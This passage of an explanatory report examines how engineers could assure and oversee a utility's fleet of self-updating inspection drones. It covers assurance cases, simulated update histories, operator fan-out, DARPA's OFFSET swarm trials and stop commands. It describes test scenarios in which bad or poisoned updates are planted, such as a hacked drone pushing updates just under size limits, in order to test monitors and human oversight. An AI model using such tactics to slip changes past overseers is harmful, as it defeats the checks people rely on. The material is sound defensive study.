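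A later study tested one of the cloakroom's rules, that robots must never enter a red zone in front of the fire exit. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, placed five robots in an arena 3.7 m square. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. A probabilistic model checker examined the same rule. All the methods found that the robots broke it, but the detailed simulator was wrong about how badly:

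| Average time per trial | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the surrounding buffer zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the buffer zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The real robots ran the same code as those in the detailed simulator. If the rule had allowed 60 seconds in the red zone, the swarm would have passed in the simulator but failed in reality. Part of the gap between the simulated and real results may be due to chance, since the robots move at random and there were few trials. The tracking cameras also lost between 10% and 21% of the position data.

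The model checker's agreement is less convincing than it looks, because the team set the values in its model using averages from the two simulators. The checker examined every possible path through that model, but an error in the simulators would have affected all of them.

AERoS does not cover robots that learn. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest using AMLAS for those robots, but AMLAS deals with models that finish training before use. The team had also not yet worked through a complete example. To adapt the process, the utility would have to specify in stage 3 what data its updates may use and test the resulting policies in stage 5.

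### Bounds on a network whose weights move

Mathematical bounds can cover every input in a range, which no number of test flights can do. For example, if one unit of a neural network outputs max(0, 2a − 3b + 1), where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must be between 0.9 and 1.9. Software can compute such ranges for each layer in turn, ending with the drone's command.

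The weights can be ranges too. If updates are allowed to change the 2 and the −3 by up to 0.1 each, the output stays between 0.83 and 1.97 whatever the drone learns. Like the earlier bound on the distance between old and new weights, this guarantee still holds after updates, as long as a frozen part of the software enforces the 0.1 limit.

However, the range is now 14% wider. If each of ten layers widened it by that much, the final range would be 3.7 times as wide and might include a collision that no real policy would cause. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports severe scaling problems when engineers try to verify large models directly. It also warns that software can reason correctly about a scene even though the camera model has left out a pedestrian. Similarly, a proof that a drone stays 3 m from every detected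 conductor does not cover conductors it fails to detect.

### Running the update rule through simulated months

The most direct way to find out how an update rule will change a policy is to run it. The test for forgetting proposed earlier runs the rule on recorded calm flights, but old logs don't reflect how each new version affects the data for the next update. To include this effect, engineers can simulate six months of missions in which the drones fly each week under the latest version, and test every version against the same emergencies.

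Each six-month history counts as one test of the update rule, however many missions it contains. If 300 independent histories produce no unsafe policy, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such histories would produce one. The 300 histories add up to 150 years of simulated operation. A simulator that runs 100 times faster than real time would take 18 months to complete them on one computer, or between five and six days on 100 computers.

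The histories should include misleading and hostile data:

- a calm summer before the first winter storm
- a wind sensor that reads too low for a month
- a hacked drone whose updates stay just under the size limit and always push in the same direction
- technicians who repeatedly label sunlit hot joints as healthy

Engineers can also use adaptive stress testing here. The search program would choose the training data instead of the gusts, and look for the most plausible six months of data that would produce a dangerous policy.

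This evidence covers only the first 26 updates. After that, the utility would have to simulate a longer period or return the fleet to the approved policy. It would also have to repeat the tests if an agent rewrote the update rule, because the earlier tests would apply to a rule that the fleet no longer uses.

### The assumptions behind an assurance case

Engineers combine their evidence in an assurance case, which should also list the assumptions behind each claim. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) develops one for a hypothetical neural-network system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the report, but it does not represent FAA policy.

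Their argument requires engineers to show that they have specified the right behaviour, that the system carries it out, and that anything else the system does is harmless. The third requirement is the hardest to meet for a self-modifying policy, because it covers behaviour the policy has not learned yet. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) similarly points out that traditional assurance cases assume that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage each change. Weekly automatic updates could undermine all of these assumptions.

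Most claims also hold only within the operational design domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, note that such domains are only approximations of real conditions. They propose deriving them from recorded data. For a single quantity such as wind speed, a simplified version of their formula is

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − α_i(x)), with α_i(x) = exp(−(x − x_i)²/(2σ²))

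Each x_i is a recorded condition, σ sets how far its influence extends, and x is inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. Suppose the only nearby test took place at 8 m/s and σ is 1 m/s. The score is 0.61 at 9 m/s but only 0.01 at 11 m/s, so the drone would stop learning or turn back. The utility shouldn't automatically add every completed flight to the data, though, because any weather that the drones happened to survive would then count as tested.

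### When field data can withdraw a claim

An assumption can turn out to be false long after engineers have approved the system. In *continuous assurance*, engineers update the argument for approving the system as evidence arrives from operation. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching monitors to individual claims about a nuclear inspection robot. If an assumption failed, or confidence in a claim dropped below a set level such as 95%, the software would reopen the claim. Engineers would then decide which other claims were still valid and which evidence to produce again. So far, the team has worked out only the part that applies before deployment.

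*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) would require evidence to carry a timestamp and a link to earlier versions, so that nobody mistakes an old result for a test of the current policy. *CUBICS* (2026) criticises runtime monitors for typically reporting only whether a system has broken a limit, not how confident engineers should be about its failure rate.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate how much confidence should change. They give each claim three values that add up to 1:

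belief = r/(r + s + 2)
disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Here r is the number of observations that support the claim and s is the number that count against it. In their example, a model had detected 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. They then ran the model in a driving simulator and checked ten images at a time. An image counted as a violation if the model missed at least half of the nearby cones.

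Suppose three of the ten images are violations. Adding them to the old counts would lower the belief only to 0.955, because there were so many earlier observations. Herd and Heinemann instead shift belief directly to disbelief when violations occur, so confidence falls at once and recovers slowly. This makes sense for a policy that changes, since a long record of success may belong to versions no longer in use. For the same reason, engineers should also add uncertainty after each update.

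The method is riskier for hot joints. Every cone's position was known in the simulator, but the utility rarely learns which joints the model has missed, so confidence in the model could rise as it stopped reporting hot joints. The utility would have to base its counts on the independent checks described earlier.

Operators would need to decide in advance what the drones should do if a claim in the safety argument fails. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) states that an automated vehicle should never be in service without a valid safety argument. By that standard, the drones would have to land or return to a policy whose safety argument is still valid.

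### An assurance argument for the 50 drones

The utility should first decide how much harm it can accept, then derive a target for each component from that. Pai does this for the taxiing aircraft. The limit for losing the warning is one in 1,000 flight hours, and the learned detector's share of that is 4 × 10^-4 per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves the detector's share to 2 × 10^-4 per sign.

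For the drones, the top claim might be that during the next 26 weekly updates, within the stated conditions, the fleet will have fewer than one collision per 100,000 flight hours and report at least 99% of hot joints. It would rest on five narrower claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The safety filter stops 99.9% of dangerous commands | A proof, and 3,000 injected faults without a miss | The drones can brake as hard as the proof assumes |
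| The policy issues at most one dangerous command per 100 flight hours | 300 simulated six-month histories | Simulated gusts and radio delays are realistic |
| A bad update from one drone does not take over the fleet | Planted updates, size limits and staggered releases | Few drones learn the same mistake |
| The drones detect when they leave the tested conditions | Tests just beyond each limit | Engineers have recorded every condition that matters |
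| The reporting model finds 99% of hot joints after every update | 300 known hot joints without a miss, and random inspections | The known joints resemble those that will fail |

Multiplying the figures in the first two claims gives 0.01 × 0.001 = 10^-5 collisions per hour. If the drones each fly four hours a day, that is one collision every 500 days. If the simulations understate dangerous commands by a factor of four, the largest error in the cloakroom table, it is one every 125 days. If each of the five claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%.

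The claim about hot joints is the weakest part of the argument, because no safety filter backs up the reporting model. The model's test images also come from joints that somebody has already found, so they may include few of the slow faults that a learning monitor is most likely to miss. The argument could support limited updates to the flight policy once the filter has passed its tests, but it is a poor basis for letting the reporting policy update itself.

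### Comparing predictions with the operating record

There is little evidence of how well such arguments predict failures in service. The cloakroom study compared simulation with real robots, but only in a laboratory and for a few minutes at a time. Herd and Heinemann tested their method in simulation, while the nuclear robot and the runway system are illustrative cases. None of the drone makers discussed earlier has a public record of a learning fleet that could be used to check predictions.

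The utility could create such a record by publishing its predictions before deployment. It would let 25 drones learn, keep the other 25 on the frozen policy, and predict each group's results for every month. Collisions would be too rare to test the predictions, since each group would average only 0.18 in six months. But at one dangerous command per 100 flight hours, each group would average about 182 dangerous commands in that time, and the count would usually fall between 155 and 209 by chance. A count of 400 would show that the tests had been wrong, even if the filter had prevented every collision.

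For the reporting model, the utility would predict how many missed hot joints the technicians' random inspections will find. An outside body should hold the predictions and count the results, so that nobody can change either afterwards.

If the predictions are equally wrong for both groups, the simulator is probably at fault. If they hold for the frozen drones but get worse each month for the learning ones, the tests of the update rule have missed something. The utility could then use the month in which the two groups' results start to differ to judge how far ahead it can rely on such tests.

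## Can operators notice and stop a bad change?

If the learning drones issue dangerous commands more often than their makers predicted, somebody in the control room has to notice and act. Human oversight includes three tasks that need different skills and allow different amounts of time. An engineer approves or rejects a change before it takes effect, usually with hours to spare. An operator notices how a change is affecting drones in service. Somebody then has to stop the fleet, perhaps within seconds.

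### Approving a change that nobody can read

An engineer would learn almost nothing about how the drones will fly from reading the network's weights. Reading a million weights at one per second would also take more than 11 days without sleep.

Reviewers can compare how the current policy and the candidate policy behave. If software runs both on 10,000 logged situations and their commands differ noticeably in 100 of them, an engineer could study those cases in under two hours, at a minute each. A utility could do this every week, but the engineer would see only logged situations, and logs from a calm summer include few gusts.

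An agent's memory is easier to read because the notes are in plain language, but reviewing them takes time and can still miss a bad change. If the planning agent writes two notes per mission, 200 missions a day produce 400 notes, which take over three hours to read at 30 seconds each. The more serious problem is that harmless notes can make an agent less careful, as Zhao and colleagues found. A reviewer could therefore judge every note correctly and still approve a bad change, so somebody has to test the agent with its new notes loaded.

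Reviewers may also trust the software too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports without looking for evidence against it. Cummings and Mitchell warn in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) that this bias becomes a significant problem as automation gains authority. They add that an operator may not understand new or uncertain conditions well enough to tell whether the automation is working. The FirstEnergy operator made a mistake of this kind in 2003 when he dismissed a warning call, partly because his own screens showed no alarm.

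Seeing that an update passed the automatic check could make an engineer much more likely to approve it. Suppose the check misses one harmful update a year. If an engineer who hasn't seen the result would reject 80% of such updates, the utility would release one about every five years. If seeing "passed" on the screen lowers the rejection rate to 20%, the utility would release one every 15 months. Both rejection rates are assumptions, because none of the experiments on agents or drones described earlier measured how well people spot a harmful change before it takes effect. The utility could measure its own rate by slipping known bad updates into the queue and having engineers record a verdict before they see the check's result.

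### How many drones can one person watch?

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that name for the number of robots one person can operate at once. The estimate depends on *neglect time*, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use to measure a robot's autonomy. It is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. With neglect time NT and interaction time IT, the attention each robot then needs, the formula is

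FO = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can fly for 10 minutes unattended and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can serve 30 others in the meantime. One operator can therefore handle 31 drones, a number called the fan-out, and two operators can handle the utility's 50 drones. If an update cuts the unattended time to 2 minutes, the fan-out falls to 7 and the same fleet needs eight operators.

Cummings and Mitchell treat this as an ideal upper bound, because it assumes that the operator attends to each drone the moment it needs help. In practice, a drone may wait while the operator deals with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. They add this waiting time, WT, to the formula:

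FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

They also cite several studies in which performance suffered once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. The table shows what each correction would do to the utility's staffing:

| Assumption | Attention every 10 minutes | Attention every 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 31 drones each, 2 operators | 7 drones each, 8 operators |
| Operators busy at most 70% of the time | 21 drones each, 3 operators | 4 drones each, 13 operators |
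| 40 seconds of waiting per intervention | 11 drones each, 5 operators | 3 drones each, 17 operators |

The 40 seconds is an assumption, but not an extreme one. It lowers the figure of 31 by 65%, and Cummings and Mitchell found that predicted capacity fell by up to 67% when they added waiting times to a simulation in which people supervised four aircraft. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Even when the aircraft acted on their own and people stepped in only for exceptions, predicted capacity fell by 36%.

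The formula also treats the vehicles as independent, but drones that share a policy are not. If a bad update makes all 50 drones need help at once, two operators handling 25 each will take eight minutes to reach the last ones.

A self-modifying policy can also mislead operators about how long they can leave a drone alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can actually manage by itself and how long the operator thinks it can. In the study, both of the usual fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the paper's own model predicts a larger shortfall the further the operator's estimate is from the true value. After the update in the example, an operator who still trusts the old figure would check each drone every 10 minutes and leave it flying badly for about eight of those minutes. That operator would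 not feel overworked, so a workload survey would not reveal the problem.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence on workload comes from OFFSET, a programme in which the US military research agency DARPA tested large swarms in mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* At the final exercise, in November 2021, two commanders mostly took turns directing a swarm of ground robots and drones from a room where they couldn't see it. They used a virtual-reality headset to give orders such as "survey this building", and the software could choose which vehicles to send.

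Every five seconds, a program estimated the commander's workload on a scale of 0 to 100 from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) were 60 or higher, which the program counted as overload. The true share is uncertain. Watching the display was a large part of the job, but the headset had no eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload from a model of a person supervising one aircraft.

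Some periods were also harder than the average. On 16 November, one commander sent out 74 real vehicles in 35 minutes in front of official visitors, and 16% of the estimates were overloads. The longest overload in the exercise, at four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles. A fault can evidently burden a commander more than a large swarm that is working well.

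Delayed data also caused trouble. One commander recalled sending orders when the displayed positions were at least 30 seconds old, and said, "We were flying blind." A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 300 m in 30 seconds.

Despite these results, the utility may still need more than one person. Both commanders had helped develop the system, and other people acted as safety spotters, changed batteries and ran the software that passed on the orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team that divided the human work into five roles, including a "swarm health engineer" who watched the network and individual robots. The British swarm near Usk flew with one safety pilot per drone.

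Adams and colleagues measured how busy the commanders were and described how the missions went, but they did not test whether a commander would notice a change in the drones' behavior.

### Counting what nobody sees

A gradual change is hard to see on a screen, but software can detect it by counting dangerous commands. If the 50 drones each fly four hours a day and average one dangerous command per 100 flight hours, their safety filters will log about 14 a week. If an update doubles that rate, an operator who watches half the fleet would see about 14 a week instead of seven, spread over 700 flight hours, and could easily miss the difference. An alarm set to go off at 23 or more a week across the whole fleet would catch the change within a week 85% of the time, with about one false alarm a year.

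The count takes a week, which is a long time to fly a bad policy. If the utility releases updates weekly, the next version arrives just as the count finishes. The utility could wait longer between releases or accept more false alarms. The counter would not help detect unreported hot joints.

### What "stop" means in the air

A ground robot can usually just stop, but a drone has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere it can land. Its automatic fallback reacts when that drone gets close to a limit. The operator's stop command is for cases where no drone has reached a limit, but somebody has decided that the fleet should not carry on. Each version of the command is dangerous somewhere:

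| Command | When it makes sense | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the motors | The drone is about to hit something worse than the ground | Anyone is below; from 30 m, it lands at up to 24 m/s |
| Land here | The ground below is clear | The drone is above people, a road, water or a live conductor |
| Hover | The wind is light and the drone knows its position | Strong wind, jammed positioning or a low battery |
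| Return home | The route is clear and the battery has enough charge | A headwind, or many drones on crossing routes |

A drone can fail to return home even when its battery looked sufficient on the way out. A drone that flies at 12 m/s in still air covers 5 km in about seven minutes, but against an 8 m/s wind it needs 21 minutes.

With 50 drones in the air, each may need a different command, and an operator has no time to choose them all. It would be better to send one order and let a program on each drone pick the response based on its position, battery and surroundings. Engineers should freeze that program and keep it separate from the learned policy, as they do with the safety filter. They also have to plan the responses together, to avoid the mix of holding, returning and landing drones seen in Melbourne.

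A drone that is out of radio contact can't receive an order to stop. Engineers can give it a time limit, so that it ends the mission if it has heard nothing for, say, 30 seconds. At 10 m/s, it may travel 300 m under the bad policy before the limit is reached. A five-second limit reduces this to 50 m, but brief interruptions will then also end flights that have nothing wrong with them. If each drone loses contact for more than five seconds once every ten flight hours, a fleet of 50 drones in the air will abandon an average of five flights an hour. In the OFFSET exercises, vehicles regularly lost contact because it depended on a clear line of sight to the base station.

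One of those exercises also shows that operators can notice a problem minutes before they can act on it. On 17 November, in the strongest gusts the team had flown in, the commander launched a mission at 13:31 while the display was receiving no position data. Drones of an older model began to fall almost at once. The team thinks the wind probably tilted them past a preset limit. Colleagues asked the commander to recall the drones, but the commander couldn't send orders until the data came back, and began trying at 13:37. In those six minutes, a drone flying at 10 m/s would cover 3.6 km. A separate stop button that works without the main display would have removed that delay, although returning home in such wind is also risky.

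### The drone boats off California

Two accidents with US Navy drone boats in 2025 are relevant to this question, but only indirectly. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation published in Dawn, reports that one boat stalled during a test in July and another hit its side and vaulted over the deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. An anonymous source blamed both accidents on a mixture of software failures and human error.

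According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy's preliminary finding was that an "inadvertent command" started the towed boat's engine. The Navy did not say whether the command came from a person or a technical fault.

Neither report mentions a stop command that failed or a boat that had changed its own policy, so the accidents are weak evidence about whether operators can stop a bad change. They are better evidence that a stopped vehicle can be in the way of others that are still moving, and that it can start again. The utility should therefore send a stop order to the whole fleet, and technicians should disconnect the battery before handling a landed drone.

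### Weapons that change after review

International rules could require human control over armed swarms, but so far states have agreed only on a non-binding text. The 128 states in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted the text in Geneva on 5 September 2026. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on how people should exercise judgment.

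Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the UN text's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But it says the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. This summary needs checking against the text, because Human Rights Watch had campaigned for stronger wording and states had not published the text when Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) appeared.

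If the summary is right, the deletions matter more for self-modifying weapons than for those with fixed policies. A traceability requirement, for example, could have made armed forces record which version of a policy selected a target. US Directive 3000.09 at least requires a new review when a weapon changes substantially, whereas a general demand for human control doesn't settle whether a commander who understood an earlier policy still has control after it changes.

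The convention's Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Whether the ban would cover a self-modifying weapon depends on how states define "unpredictable". A drone that adjusts three bounded gains might be allowed, while one that learns new targets in flight probably would not.

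### Planting bad changes

Researchers could measure how much operators can catch by planting bad changes in a simulated fleet and testing each oversight task separately. The participants should be trained drone operators who did not build the system. Each would supervise the fleet for five two-hour sessions, with one harmful change at an unannounced time, such as a weaker response to gusts or a tendency to cut across other drones' paths.

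Some groups would watch 10 drones and others 50, with or without a counter of dangerous commands. The researchers would need about 62 people in each group, or 620 hours of supervision, to have an 80% chance of telling a 90% detection rate from a 70% rate at the usual 5% significance level. They should also plant harmless changes that look odd, because an operator who stopped the fleet at every surprise would catch every bad change but finish few inspections.

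To test approvals, the same people would judge a series of candidate changes, but only half of the people would see the automatic check's verdict first. The difference between the two groups' judgments would directly measure automation bias. To test stopping, the researchers could fly real drones over empty ground, cut the radio link to a few of them, order the swarm to land, and time how long the last drone takes to land.

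How long operators take to catch a bad change matters as much as how often they catch one. If they catch nine bad changes in ten but need 20 minutes each time, the safety filters have to keep the drones apart without help for those 20 minutes. The utility should set the fleet's speed and spacing with that in mind.
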